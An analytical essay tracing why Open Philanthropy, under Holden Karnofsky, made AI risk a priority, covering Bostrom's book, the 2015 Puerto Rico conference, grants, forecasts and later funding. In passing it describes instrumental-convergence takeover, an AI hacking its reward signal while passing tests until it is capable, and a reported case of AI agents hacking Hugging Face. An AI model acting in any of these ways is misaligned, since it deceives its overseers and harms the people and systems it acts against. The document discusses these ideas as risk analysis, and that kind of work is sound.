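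Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. One candidate is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable. An AI that has to make ten paperclips and already has a working factory is almost certain to succeed, and trying to seize the planet could easily lower its chances by provoking people to switch it off. Bostrom replies to cases like this that the AI can never be completely certain it has made exactly ten, so it always has some use for more resources, if only to keep counting. That reply works for an AI that cares about even the smallest gain in probability and is powerful enough to pursue it without risk, but not for one that stops when the job is probably done, so the argument depends on what kind of agent people build.

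Language models have also made the literal-minded paperclip machine seem less likely. Bostrom's examples suggest a programmer who writes down a goal and leaves something out, whereas a model trained on vast amounts of human writing can usually tell what a person meant by a request. Getting a machine to act on what it understands remains a problem, and Open Philanthropy had already noted in 2015 that machine learning had made much more progress on acquiring knowledge than on acquiring appropriate goals. Nobody writes a modern neural network's goals directly, and researchers cannot simply read them from its billions of numerical parameters.

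Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares made a starker case for the same danger in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, accepted that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone and considered this the strongest part of the book. It objected that several later steps rested on premises the book neither stated nor defended, though the reviewer could not confidently call those premises false. Karnofsky has not returned to his earlier scepticism. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), he believes that humanity is handling the arrival of human-level AI about as badly as possible. He now works at Anthropic, so he is not a detached judge, though the remark does not flatter the industry.

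### How the reception changed Karnofsky's mind

In the account he wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2016, Karnofsky was trying to explain why he had stopped believing that experts had strong, unstated arguments against MIRI. He called the book's publication and the general reaction to it the "most dramatic update" on that question, and gave these reasons:

- The book got a great deal of positive attention, some of it from public figures.
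- Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a value alignment problem.
- None of the explicit criticisms that Karnofsky saw, including those from AI researchers, seemed compelling to him.
- He saw no AI researcher use anything like his own argument that people could build AI as a tool instead of an agent.
- Friends who worked in AI gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

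Karnofsky would have "strongly predicted" that AI researchers would ignore the book or pan it. Bostrom had stated the case more clearly and carefully than MIRI, but Karnofsky did not say that any new argument in the book had won him over. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), a shorter public version, again mentions the book's reception, along with Karnofsky's growing acquaintance with AI researchers and the reports he heard from a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico.

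The book helped him test whether AI researchers had a strong refutation of the case for AI risk. Experts could easily ignore MIRI, a small charity with few credentials, so their silence about it was little evidence either way. An Oxford professor's bestseller was harder to ignore, so researchers who had a strong refutation now had more reason to present one.

An invented example shows how much such a test could change someone's mind. Suppose a person is 70% confident that strong counterarguments exist. If they do exist, there is a 10% chance that the person sees no good rebuttal after the book comes out. If they do not exist, that chance is 60% rather than 100%, because the person might mistake a bad rebuttal for a good one. The probability that strong counterarguments exist and the person sees no good rebuttal is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The probability that they do not exist and the person sees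 no good rebuttal is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. After seeing no good rebuttal, the person should therefore lower their confidence that strong counterarguments exist from 70% to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.18), or 28%.

The result depends heavily on the starting point and on how likely the experts were to speak up:

| Belief in strong counterarguments before the book | Chance of no good rebuttal if they exist | Chance of no good rebuttal if they do not | Belief afterwards |
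|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 60% | 28% |
| 70% | 40% | 60% | 61% |
| 40% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% | 31% |

There are reasons to doubt the 10%. Russell said his colleagues ignored AI risk because they were busy and thought the subject faintly embarrassing, which applied just as well after July 2014. His explanation counts against Karnofsky's assumption in 2012 that silent experts must have had good arguments, but it also makes their continued silence poor evidence that they had none. The Edge discussion was a weak test too, because only Russell and Brooks, of the 18 people the site lists as commenting, were prominent AI researchers, and Muehlhauser suspected that some of the critics had not had time to read the book. Karnofsky also judged for himself which criticisms were compelling, and by then he was inclined to take the risk seriously.

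His friends' accounts are better evidence. If the book's points were new to AI researchers, those researchers could not already have had a refutation of them. The accounts are second-hand and come from an unknown number of people, but they bear directly on the question and do not depend on anyone's willingness to write a rebuttal.

Open Philanthropy took the argument from silence further in its 2015 report. After the Puerto Rico conference, many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". Open Philanthropy was unsure whether they had meant to endorse concern about losing control of AI. If they had, it saw a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they had not, it thought that signing without comment meant they were probably not engaging with the question, and it took this as a reason to err on the side of concern too. The argument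 is not completely circular, because the researchers could have refused to sign or publicly rejected the idea, and either would presumably have counted against concern. But the signatures cannot be very strong evidence for concern, since Open Philanthropy drew the same conclusion from both readings of them.

### How much the book changed

Karnofsky's view had already shifted considerably when the book came out. By his own account, he began to change his mind after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people working in AI and sensed that their colleagues were uninterested in MIRI's concerns but had no concrete reasons to dismiss them. He described this attitude in a note of June 2014 too, though as a guess. He may have skimmed the book by then, but nobody had yet reacted to it in public. The lower rows of the table are therefore probably closer to his situation than the upper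 ones, because the book's reception made him more confident in a view he already leaned towards.

Russell's agreement was not new either. Karnofsky counted it as part of the reaction to the book, but Russell had told GiveWell much the same thing in February, and Berger's post in June had named him among those who were concerned. Russell had also distinguished, much as Karnofsky did, between agents and "theorem-provers" that only evaluate propositions. He thought agents were more dangerous, but he did not treat the distinction as a reason to stop worrying.

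In documents from the time, the book has a smaller role than in Karnofsky's 2016 account. In an early 2015 update on its priorities, Open Philanthropy mentioned *Superintelligence* only as an example of the arguments on which it had hoped to hear experts' views. It had paused its investigation when it learned of the Puerto Rico conference, and it called the conference, rather than the book, a "major update". Biosecurity was still its top priority among global catastrophic risks, with AI in the next group alongside geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. The update may not reflect Karnofsky's own thinking, which he knew better than anyone. But he was writing two years later, and people tend to remember a gradual change as a few vivid moments.

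Open Philanthropy stated in its 2015 report that it did not endorse all of the arguments in Bostrom's book. It gave equal weight to the use of AI by governments and others for war or social control, a danger that FHI and MIRI had not made a major focus. Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, suggested that this might be among the most serious and least studied risks.

The reception also gave Karnofsky a reason to hesitate. Open Philanthropy looked for neglected causes, and AI risk now had a bestseller, an open letter and $10 million from Musk. He worried that whatever had convinced him had also convinced others, in which case the field might no longer need Open Philanthropy's money.

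## The view that researchers' opinions and AI progress decided the matter

Karnofsky wondered whether AI risk still needed Open Philanthropy's money because of the attention it was getting, much of which followed a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Sixteen months after the conference, Open Philanthropy announced that AI risk would be a major priority. By then it had talked to many more AI researchers, helped to pay for a research competition and come to think that AI might transform the world within 20 years. Little of this evidence came from FHI, so although Bostrom's book may have started the debate, other people may have settled it.

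### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer organisation in Boston, held the conference to discuss the opportunities and dangers of AI. Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt attended for Open Philanthropy. Soon afterwards, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. The open letter that followed the conference linked to a list of research priorities that included losing control of advanced AI among many other concerns. Someone who cared only about legal liability for self-driving cars could therefore have signed it.

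In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky explained that he had never taken the letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, because its statements were so broad. But from everything he knew by then, including reports from the conference, he concluded that he had been wrong in 2012 to suspect that there were strong, unstated counterarguments. If AI researchers had a refutation, a conference on the subject was an obvious place to present it. The conference was an imperfect test, though, because researchers who thought the subject silly had little reason to go.

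Karnofsky also concluded that nobody was an expert on AI risk in the sense he had once assumed. The risks combined technical and social questions that belonged to no branch of computer science, and he knew of no one who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. This limits how much AI researchers' opinions can explain. The researchers could remove his main reason for doubt, but by his own reasoning they were not qualified to show that the danger was real.

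### What the signatures could show

Open Philanthropy's 2015 report on AI risk treated the signatures as a reason for concern whether the signatories feared losing control of AI or had not thought about it. Probability theory limits this kind of reasoning. A person's confidence today must equal the average of the confidence they would have after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely that outcome is. So if two outcomes would raise their confidence, some other outcome must lower it.

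Suppose that someone thinks it 50% likely that losing control of AI is a serious risk. They see a 30% chance that researchers will endorse the concern, which would raise their confidence to 70%, and a 50% chance that researchers will sign without engaging with it, which would raise their confidence to 55%. That leaves a 20% chance that researchers will refuse to sign or publicly reject the idea. If *x* is their confidence after a rejection, then

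0.5 = (0.3 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.55) + (0.2 × *x*)

and *x* is 0.075. A rejection would have to reduce their confidence from 50% to 7.5%. With these numbers, anyone who would not move that far has no business treating inattention as a sign of danger. Open Philanthropy probably would not have moved that far without a good argument to go with the rejection, since it had already found most of the public criticism unconvincing.

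The reasoning works better as a case for funding. Open Philanthropy wrote that if the signatories had not engaged with the question, people in a strong position to examine it might be failing to do so. That would be a reason to fund research into whether AI is dangerous, though not evidence that it is. Under the funder's criteria, researchers' endorsement would show that the problem was important, and their inattention would show that it was neglected. The report counted only these favourable implications, but each finding would also weaken the case on the other criterion. Researchers who shared the concern might do the work without Open Philanthropy's help, and researchers who had never considered it gave no support to the claim of danger.

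Other evidence from 2015 and 2016 could more easily have counted against making AI risk a priority. The research competition could have attracted poor proposals, Musk could have paid for all the good ones, and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers could have told it that transformative AI was a century away.

### Biosecurity first

Open Philanthropy ranked biosecurity above AI in March 2015, but it already considered AI "highly important and worthy of investment". It saw biosecurity as the most threatening risk on its list "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". It put biosecurity first largely because the work suited a full-time specialist. Governments spent a lot on preparing for pandemics, philanthropists spent little, and a funder had to choose between local, national and international bodies. In AI risk, by contrast, there were few people to fund, and nobody yet knew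 what work Musk's gift would leave unfunded.

Eight months after the book and two months after the conference, Open Philanthropy accepted that AI risk was important but did not know whether another donor would make a difference. This suggests that neither the book nor the conference was enough by itself.

In May 2016, Karnofsky wrote that he had long considered the cause important and neglected, and that his biggest reservation had been tractability. In the 2015 documents, however, the main open question is whether the field was crowded. Both accounts can be true, because nobody could have called the field crowded before Musk's gift. But the doubt about crowding is what delayed a decision in 2015, and Open Philanthropy tried to resolve it by looking at what Musk's money could not pay for.

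### The grant to the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute invited researchers to compete for $6 million of Musk's money. Nearly 300 applied, asking for a total of almost $100 million. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Lempel reviewed the first round of applications with Dario Amodei, and they found that $6 million would leave several promising proposals unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told the organisers to expect at least $1 million. Its representatives attended the final panel meeting in June and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals the panel thought strongest.

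The extra money also solved an accounting problem. Musk's gift had to fund $2 million of research a year for three years. Projects that lasted only one or two years used up money for the early years and left some of the later money unassigned. Open Philanthropy could fund the shorter projects, and it persuaded many other applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

The competition funded 37 projects. One grant went to Tom Dietterich for work on systems that recognise when they are in an unfamiliar situation. He had told GiveWell the year before that he saw no evidence for an accelerating chain reaction of self-improvement. Researchers could do work that might help prevent Bostrom's scenario without believing in it. This made the field easier to build, but it also makes the number of applications a poor measure of how many researchers were worried.

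Application numbers are also an imperfect measure of neglect, because academics apply for most grants they have a chance of winning. The quality of the proposals is more informative. Open Philanthropy was impressed overall but found far fewer very strong proposals than the organisers' estimate had led it to expect. GiveWell noted that the organisers had a reason to present the proposals favourably, because they were asking Open Philanthropy for money while also advising it on how to spend it. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, perhaps because the grants were small for the effort involved. The winning projects included relatively little on deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI.

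Open Philanthropy estimated in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) that about eight of the 37 projects had depended on its money. Six of those had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than it expected. Lempel thought taking part had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers who described their existing work as safety research without changing it.

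The grant had a larger effect on the funder. In September 2015, GiveWell announced that Open Philanthropy had raised the priority of AI risk since making the grant. Staff thought they had spent too long on it and should have put more effort into finding someone to lead their biosecurity work. But they had learned that good proposals remained after Musk's money ran out, and that the field was growing fast enough that it might need a full-time specialist. They hired a contractor, Daniel Dewey, to survey the field. Dewey had helped to run the competition while working at FHI, so this part of the evidence was not wholly independent of the institute.

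By the following May, Karnofsky had a clearer view of how crowded the field was. A few organisations worked on AI risk, most of them connected to effective altruism, and some could use much more money. Hardly any of their staff had substantial experience in mainstream AI research. Musk had turned his attention and much of his funding to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit AI laboratory. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on Musk's scale, and thought that interested governments were heavily constrained.

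### The forecast

Karnofsky also changed his mind about how soon AI might become powerful enough to matter. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave three examples of what would probably qualify:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that leads to such a change.
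- AI that could do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks behind most full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of all wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives the change.

The term "transformative AI" covers more than Bostrom's "superintelligence", which outperforms people at almost everything. A system that was useless at conversation but extremely good at designing experiments could still be transformative.

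Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that the estimate would be at least 1%.

Karnofsky first considered surveys of AI researchers. He thought the most useful was the survey of the most-cited scientists, which Bostrom had helped to conduct. Its mean date for a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs was 2034, ten years after the median. Karnofsky gave the result little weight, because respondents had probably answered without much thought and people who answer such surveys may be unusually enthusiastic about AI. He found trends in computing power even less informative.

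The larger influence was detailed discussions with Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, three advisers who worked on AI. They tried to find out whether progress would require very many specialised insights or only a few general ones. An artificial scientist was probably a long way off if reading scientific papers, choosing good questions and planning experiments each needed its own kind of program, but it might be much closer if one method could learn all three.

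Recent results had made the second possibility more plausible. Deep learning, in which a program adjusts the connections in a large artificial neural network until it performs well on examples, had improved performance on several tasks in the same few years. In a well-known image recognition contest, the best program's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. On a standard test of speech recognition, the error rate fell from about 24% in 2011 to about 8% in 2015. A single system, without separate adjustments for each game, had learned to play many Atari games about as well as people. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one.

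The three advisers and three other young researchers then listed the "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that people can do but AI could not. The list was not obviously long. Many of the problems seemed like they might share solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. The group's combined guesses suggested a chance of at least 10% within 20 years.

The same progress weakened Karnofsky's argument that people could build AI as a tool instead of an agent. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a reward, so the method produces agents more naturally than tools. Deep learning also made it very hard to see how a program reached its answers, whereas Karnofsky had expected people to be able to inspect a tool's reasoning before acting on its answers. In 2012 he had considered both developments possible but unlikely.

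Anyone could check the error rates, but outsiders could not check how they led to the 10% estimate. The list of open problems was unpublished, and Karnofsky acknowledged that outsiders could not be expected to share his trust in the advisers, who were early in their careers and close friends of his. Andrew Ng, a far more prominent researcher, knew about the same progress but thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he compared working on it to working on overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky could find no systematic argument for Ng's view, though he had little published argument for his own.

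Other critics reminded him that AI researchers had raised false hopes before. Karnofsky agreed that they had done so at least once, before the mid-1970s, and admitted that Open Philanthropy might well have believed them. But he thought they had been fairly cautious since then, so the history was a reason to discount their forecasts somewhat but not to ignore them.

A related objection was that such an extreme claim needs extraordinary evidence. How strong the evidence must be depends on the starting probability. Two transitions on this scale in about 10,000 years would suggest a chance of roughly 0.4% in any 20-year period, and evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 28 to reach the 10% forecast. Counting only the industrial revolution and the roughly 300 years since it began gives a starting chance of about 6.7%, so the evidence would have to multiply the odds by only about 1.6.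 The shorter period is a generous choice because it begins with the event it counts. But Karnofsky had a reason to prefer recent history: each revolution sped up innovation and so arguably made another one more likely.

Karnofsky also explained why this was not Pascal's Mugging, the argument from tiny probabilities that he had rejected in 2012. He had not arrived at 10% by failing to prove that the chance was lower. He would have given a much lower figure if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied, or if his advisers had been more doubtful, and he would have reconsidered if the surveys had pointed to much later dates. For comparison, he gave at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years. So the forecast, unlike the signatures, rested on an inquiry that could have reached a different conclusion, even if friends of his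 carried out most of it.

Karnofsky wrote that without the forecast, AI risk would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but not such a high priority. Because he wrote this at the time, it is the best single piece of evidence that AI progress influenced the decision, along with the reception of Bostrom's book.

### The decision of May 2016

Karnofsky argued for the new priority in a post for Open Philanthropy that May. In discussing its importance, he focused mainly on the two dangers in the 2015 report, deliberate misuse and a catastrophic accident caused by a badly specified goal. He guessed that such an accident was not very likely, because people would take precautions, but thought the stakes were high enough to outweigh the low probability. He gave less attention to unemployment and inequality, which he thought would probably develop gradually enough for people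 to respond.

He argued from the survey of the field that the risks were neglected. AI research had plenty of money, but very little of it went to reducing these risks, and academic researchers had few incentives to work on them.

Tractability was the weakest part of the case. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and work done that early could easily be useless. Karnofsky had once thought that researchers would have to redo any early work because AI methods would have changed by then. The forecast weakened that objection because methods would have less time to change in 20 years, and he most wanted to prepare for the scenario in which AI arrived soon. He had also heard about specific problems that researchers could already work on, such as how to stop a machine from hacking its own reward signal. A machine might learn how to hack the signal only once it was very capable and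 had access to the wider world, so it could pass every test before then.

Karnofsky also argued that even failed projects would help if they increased the number of skilled people thinking about AI risk. This is reasonable, since a field needs researchers before it can have results, but it makes the tractability criterion very easy to satisfy, because almost any grant that pays a capable person to think about AI would count as progress. He rated the potential for progress only as "reasonable" and relied on the other two criteria to make the case.

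In the announcement, Open Philanthropy mainly committed staff time. It planned to give AI more senior staff time than any other focus area that year, but it did not know whether it would find large grants to make. Open Philanthropy had more money than staff, so Karnofsky would normally have preferred a cause with projects ready to fund. He justified the choice as hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy's term for backing many projects that will probably fail because a few large successes may justify them all. Staff would review their progress after about a year.

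### Twenty-five conversations

In roughly the two months before the announcement, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers whom it did not know well to discuss its plans, and made a particular effort to find sceptics. It spoke to 25, of whom about three-quarters were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories and the rest were students or junior researchers.

Open Philanthropy met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected. Most of the researchers had spent little time on the subject but seemed to broadly support the plans. Karnofsky wrote that the conversations had made Open Philanthropy slightly more positive about the cause.

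He was right not to make a stronger claim. Only a couple of the 25 researchers interviewed (about 8%) were highly sceptical, but a few prominent researchers who might have been just as sceptical declined to talk. If all ten who did not take part were strong sceptics, the share would be about 12 in 35, or 34%. Nothing suggests that it was that high, but the interviews cannot rule it out. The conversations were also confidential and often short, so nobody outside Open Philanthropy can tell how hard it pressed people or what they were agreeing to. Researchers also had some reason to be polite to an organisation that might soon fund work in their field.

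General support from people who have not thought much about a question is weak evidence that the answer is right. It is better evidence that the field would not be hostile, which Open Philanthropy needed to know if it was going to pay researchers to work on AI safety. The plans already existed when the conversations took place, so the conversations could have stopped or changed the decision but did not bring it about. The previous year's conference is much more likely to have changed Karnofsky's mind.

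### Reservations and objections

Karnofsky thought there was "much room for debate" about the decision. He worried that he and his advisers were reinforcing one another's views, and he saw several ways the effort might be wasted. Predictions about such a distant technology might be worthless, or catastrophic accidents might be easy to prevent. The well-funded AI laboratories, many of which had expressed an interest in safety, might also do everything Open Philanthropy had in mind.

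Karnofsky also thought the work could do harm. Publicity about AI risk had already contributed to exaggerated press stories, and more publicity might lead governments to regulate too early. In 2016 he expected regulation to be unhelpful or even counterproductive, for instance by driving research abroad. The 2015 report had argued that careful policy research would make bad regulation less likely. That is plausible, but Karnofsky saw that people he paid to study misuse would have an incentive to draw attention to it.

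Dewey, who by 2017 led Open Philanthropy's AI work, had met researchers with a more serious objection than Ng's. Dewey (2017) reported in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that they thought making AI do what people want was so closely tied to making it useful that developers would solve the problem along the way. A company would struggle to sell a system that ignores its customers' wishes. Others thought the field had many unsolved problems and no idea how to approach them, and most researchers were somewhere in between.

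Dewey answered that if the problem proved easy, having built a field to study it would still be a pretty good outcome. But the money and staff time had other uses. Open Philanthropy had delayed its search for a biosecurity specialist in order to work on AI, so an unnecessary field would have taken resources from other work. A better answer is that commercial pressure rewards good behavior that customers can see. It does less to help developers fix a fault that appears only when a system is powerful enough to hide it or exploit it, as in Karnofsky's example of the reward signal.

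### The forecast and the money in 2026

A year after the decision, Dewey still thought the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was more than 10%. He named the year so that Open Philanthropy would not always be predicting something 20 years away. About half of those 20 years have now passed. If the probability were spread evenly, 10% over two decades would be about 0.5% a year, or 5% by 2026.

AI has not yet caused a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, so the forecast can't be judged yet. Even in 2036, one outcome will be limited evidence about whether "at least 10%" was a good forecast. If transformative AI has arrived by then, a person who said 10% will have given that outcome ten times the probability that a person who said 1% did. If it has not, the person who said 1% will have given the outcome only 1.1 times the probability that the other did. Still, the reasoning behind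 the forecast has held up well. Karnofsky thought that a few general methods might be enough for a wide range of intellectual work, and successors to the deep learning systems he described now write software and prove theorems.

The funder itself now expects transformative AI sooner than it once did. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its work in both areas writes that many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within a few years. The reasons include the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue and the rise of AI coding agents. The post also mentions that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. The incident was not a global catastrophe, but it involved existing systems, and in 2016 Karnofsky did not think the risks applied to those at all. Ng was then comparing the risks to a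 problem on an uninhabited planet.

The claim of neglectedness has aged very differently. In 2017 Dewey was surprised that so few other funders had arrived. The figures since then are of another order, even counting only what Coefficient Giving commits to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field:

| Period | Commitments |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| August 2026 alone | $352 million |
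| 2026, full-year projection | more than $1 billion |

In 2015 FHI and MIRI each had a budget of about $1 million a year. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new research organisation named Resolution, would have covered both budgets for about 80 years.

AI has not displaced the funder's older causes. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its total funding for all causes in 2025 at over $1 billion, so the AI work in the table came to about a third. According to Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, the funder is also giving $1 billion in 2026 to the charities and programmes that GiveWell recommends, and has committed another $3.5 billion for the following two years.

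More money may be coming from the AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Alexander Berger, now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole, not only to AI safety, if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since done so. It has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their stakes, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

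This money might not last. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to AI safety if the value of the leading laboratories fell by 80%, and suspects that donors such as Dustin Moskovitz are also heavily invested in AI. A commenter replied that the funding might matter less then. That would be somewhat reassuring if a crash meant that AI had stopped advancing, but shares can also collapse because investors paid too much for them.

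AI risk is no longer neglected by the standard Karnofsky used in 2016, when he could name no other private funder on the scale of Musk's $10 million, and Open Philanthropy's own spending is a large part of the reason. Coefficient Giving still thinks the field needs more money, but it now describes its own lack of staff as the main obstacle to doing more. It has responded by deciding faster. It recently took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety, whereas in 2015 it spent about half a year on a $1.2 million grant.

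## The view that a shared community shaped the decision

Two findings did much to make AI a major priority in 2016, and both came through people close to Karnofsky or to FHI. His friends helped produce the forecast, and Daniel Dewey, who had worked at FHI, surveyed the field. The people around Karnofsky may therefore explain the decision better than either the book or the progress of AI. On this view, FHI's ideas reached Open Philanthropy through friends, advisers and new employees who all belonged to the same small community.

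### The people in between

Carl Shulman's influence goes back furthest. He was one of the people who showed Karnofsky the case for AI risk in 2007. In 2013, as an FHI research associate, he told GiveWell that AI was the largest existential risk, though he expected civilisation to exist in a million years. Karnofsky wrote in his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy that Shulman's reasoning had particularly impressed him, because Shulman read the literature as critically as GiveWell did. But personal ties were clearly not enough to persuade Karnofsky, who had known Shulman for about six years before GiveWell Labs looked into AI and had rejected the cause for most of that time.

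Nick Beckstead is the closest link between the two organisations. He worked at GiveWell in the summer of 2012, went to FHI as a research fellow, and joined Open Philanthropy in 2014. While still at FHI, he interviewed its academic manager about how much more money the institute could use. In *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, Beckstead (2014) warned readers that he might be inclined to ask his own employer easy questions. He asked whether FHI had ever failed to hire someone for lack of funds, and suggested his own case a year earlier as a likely example.

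At Open Philanthropy, Beckstead wrote *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015), which sets out the reasons for working on catastrophic risks and the assumptions behind that work. He also investigated the grants to FHI, so a former employee of the institute assessed it for the funder.

A private donor, Alexander Tamas, paid for Dewey's fellowship at FHI until the summer of 2015. Open Philanthropy raised the priority of AI risk that September and then hired Dewey as a contractor, so he cannot have caused the first rise. By 2017 he was the programme officer in charge of AI risk. His survey helped Karnofsky to conclude that the field was neglected, and FHI was one of the few organisations in it, so his findings affected his former colleagues' chances of a grant. He could hardly have exaggerated how few organisations there were, because anyone could count them.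 But his loyalties could have affected his judgement of how much more money they could use well.

These relationships continued after Dewey left the staff. In May 2021, Open Philanthropy supported his work on the value alignment problem with a $175,000 grant. According to Open Philanthropy, Beckstead was the grant's investigator.

Other people moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy too late to influence the 2016 decision, though their moves show how close the two organisations became. Joseph Carlsmith, a former research assistant at FHI, joined in September 2018. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had been FHI's director of research, also joined after the decision, to work on biosecurity.

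### What Karnofsky disclosed

Most of what outsiders know about Karnofsky's social ties comes from his own disclosures. In the 2016 account he wrote that he and Beckstead were housemates and that he had heard some other people's views through Beckstead. His other housemates sympathised with effective altruism without being closely involved, and outside work he saw little of anyone else in the community. He thought his changing social circle had affected his opinions, but called it "a relatively minor" factor. People are not good at judging how much their friends influence them, so his estimate should not count for much.

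In earlier years he had worried that he was too fond of how these people argued. They reasoned explicitly, appealed to Bayes's rule and cared more about intense debate than politeness, all of which he enjoyed. He suspected that he and they both overrated arguments made in this style. To correct for this, he tried to become more like people with solid achievements in the world, and he would have expected closer study to move him towards their views. Instead he moved towards the views of the effective altruists. By 2016 he thought that successful people, including successful AI researchers, were often too busy to think carefully about questions outside their main work.

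Two of his changes of mind also supported each other. Once he believed that AI risk was real, he credited the community with having seen it early. As he came to think better of the community, he became more inclined to trust its arguments, including those about AI. To the extent that he trusted the community because it had seen AI risk early, he was counting one discovery twice. He also had some other reasons to trust it, since several of its organisations had lasted longer and seemed better run than he had expected.

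He was also impressed that Open Philanthropy's three criteria had led it to causes that effective altruists already favoured, such as farm animal welfare and biosecurity. But effective altruists had helped the funder, so some agreement was to be expected, and it is weaker evidence of their judgement than if the funder had worked independently. When GiveWell looked in 2014 for people who compared catastrophic risks with one another, it found that most of them had connections to effective altruism, and it acknowledged its own "strong ties" to the community. It had consulted Shulman and commissioned Beckstead to study disaster shelters.

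### Paying for the community

As late as October 2015, Open Philanthropy did not fund groups that promoted effective altruism, apart from one small grant. Karnofsky (2015), in *Why the Open Philanthropy Project isn't currently funding organizations*, explained that the grants would take up a lot of senior staff time and that other donors were well placed to make them. He said the decision was not a judgement against the groups.

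He also thought such grants carried risks. Open Philanthropy would have an incentive to favour groups that promoted GiveWell, and might find it hard to distinguish promoting GiveWell from doing good. If its choices seemed arbitrary, people who wanted money might stop being "honest peers" and try to work out how to please it. Other donors might also give less, leaving the groups dependent on fewer sources of income.

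Within a year he had changed his mind. He now regarded effective altruists as the nearest thing Open Philanthropy had to a "peer group", people who shared its goal of doing as much good as possible and so could be unusually useful collaborators and critics. He had also come to think that open-ended support for people who share a philanthropist's values is one of the best uses of money. Staff time had been a major obstacle, but he thought Beckstead could run the programme without using much of it. While at Open Philanthropy, Beckstead also sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism's parent charity, according to *Nick Beckstead*, a profile on the Centre's website. The Centre was an obvious candidate for such grants.

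The change of policy matters because Open Philanthropy began to pay for the growth of a community whose opinions it used as evidence, and its critics in that community now had more to lose by disagreeing with it. Karnofsky's worry about honest peers had been about relationships, but it applies just as well to the quality of the advice. The change does not explain why FHI got money, because the old policy had never applied to organisations that worked on global catastrophic risks.

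Open Philanthropy later brought more people into these decisions. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a group of staff and trusted outside advisers who voted on how to divide a budget among the largest grantees in the community. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*, this committee, rather than a single officer, investigated a grant for doctoral students at FHI. Such a vote limits the influence of any one member's friendships but does little to correct a mistaken belief that all the members share.

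### Expertise or an echo chamber

Karnofsky raised the main objection himself. When he announced the new priority in May 2016, he wrote that Open Philanthropy's thinking might suffer from an "echo chamber" in which its closest technical advisers and the effective altruists reinforced its belief that AI risk was important. In the same post, he presented its connections as an advantage. Dewey had worked at FHI and the Future of Life Institute and had been a research associate at MIRI, so Open Philanthropy had access to the people who had done most to analyse the problem.

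There is a good case for asking such people. A donor who wants to fight malaria talks to malaria researchers, and nobody objects that they all think malaria is a serious problem. Very few people had thought about AI risk at any length before 2014, so a funder that ignored them would have had to rely on people who had barely considered it.

Karnofsky went further in a post on hits-based giving, explaining why Open Philanthropy did not put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. He wrote that if he barred his friends from advising him or asking for money, he would lose some of the advice he valued most. And if a few grants do most of the good, rejecting one of them could be a worse mistake than making several poor grants. He accepted that the risk of bias was real. Staff had to disclose their ties to whoever made the decision, look for the best counterarguments, try to understand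 the main issues for themselves, ask how their relationships might be affecting them, and consult colleagues who had no such ties.

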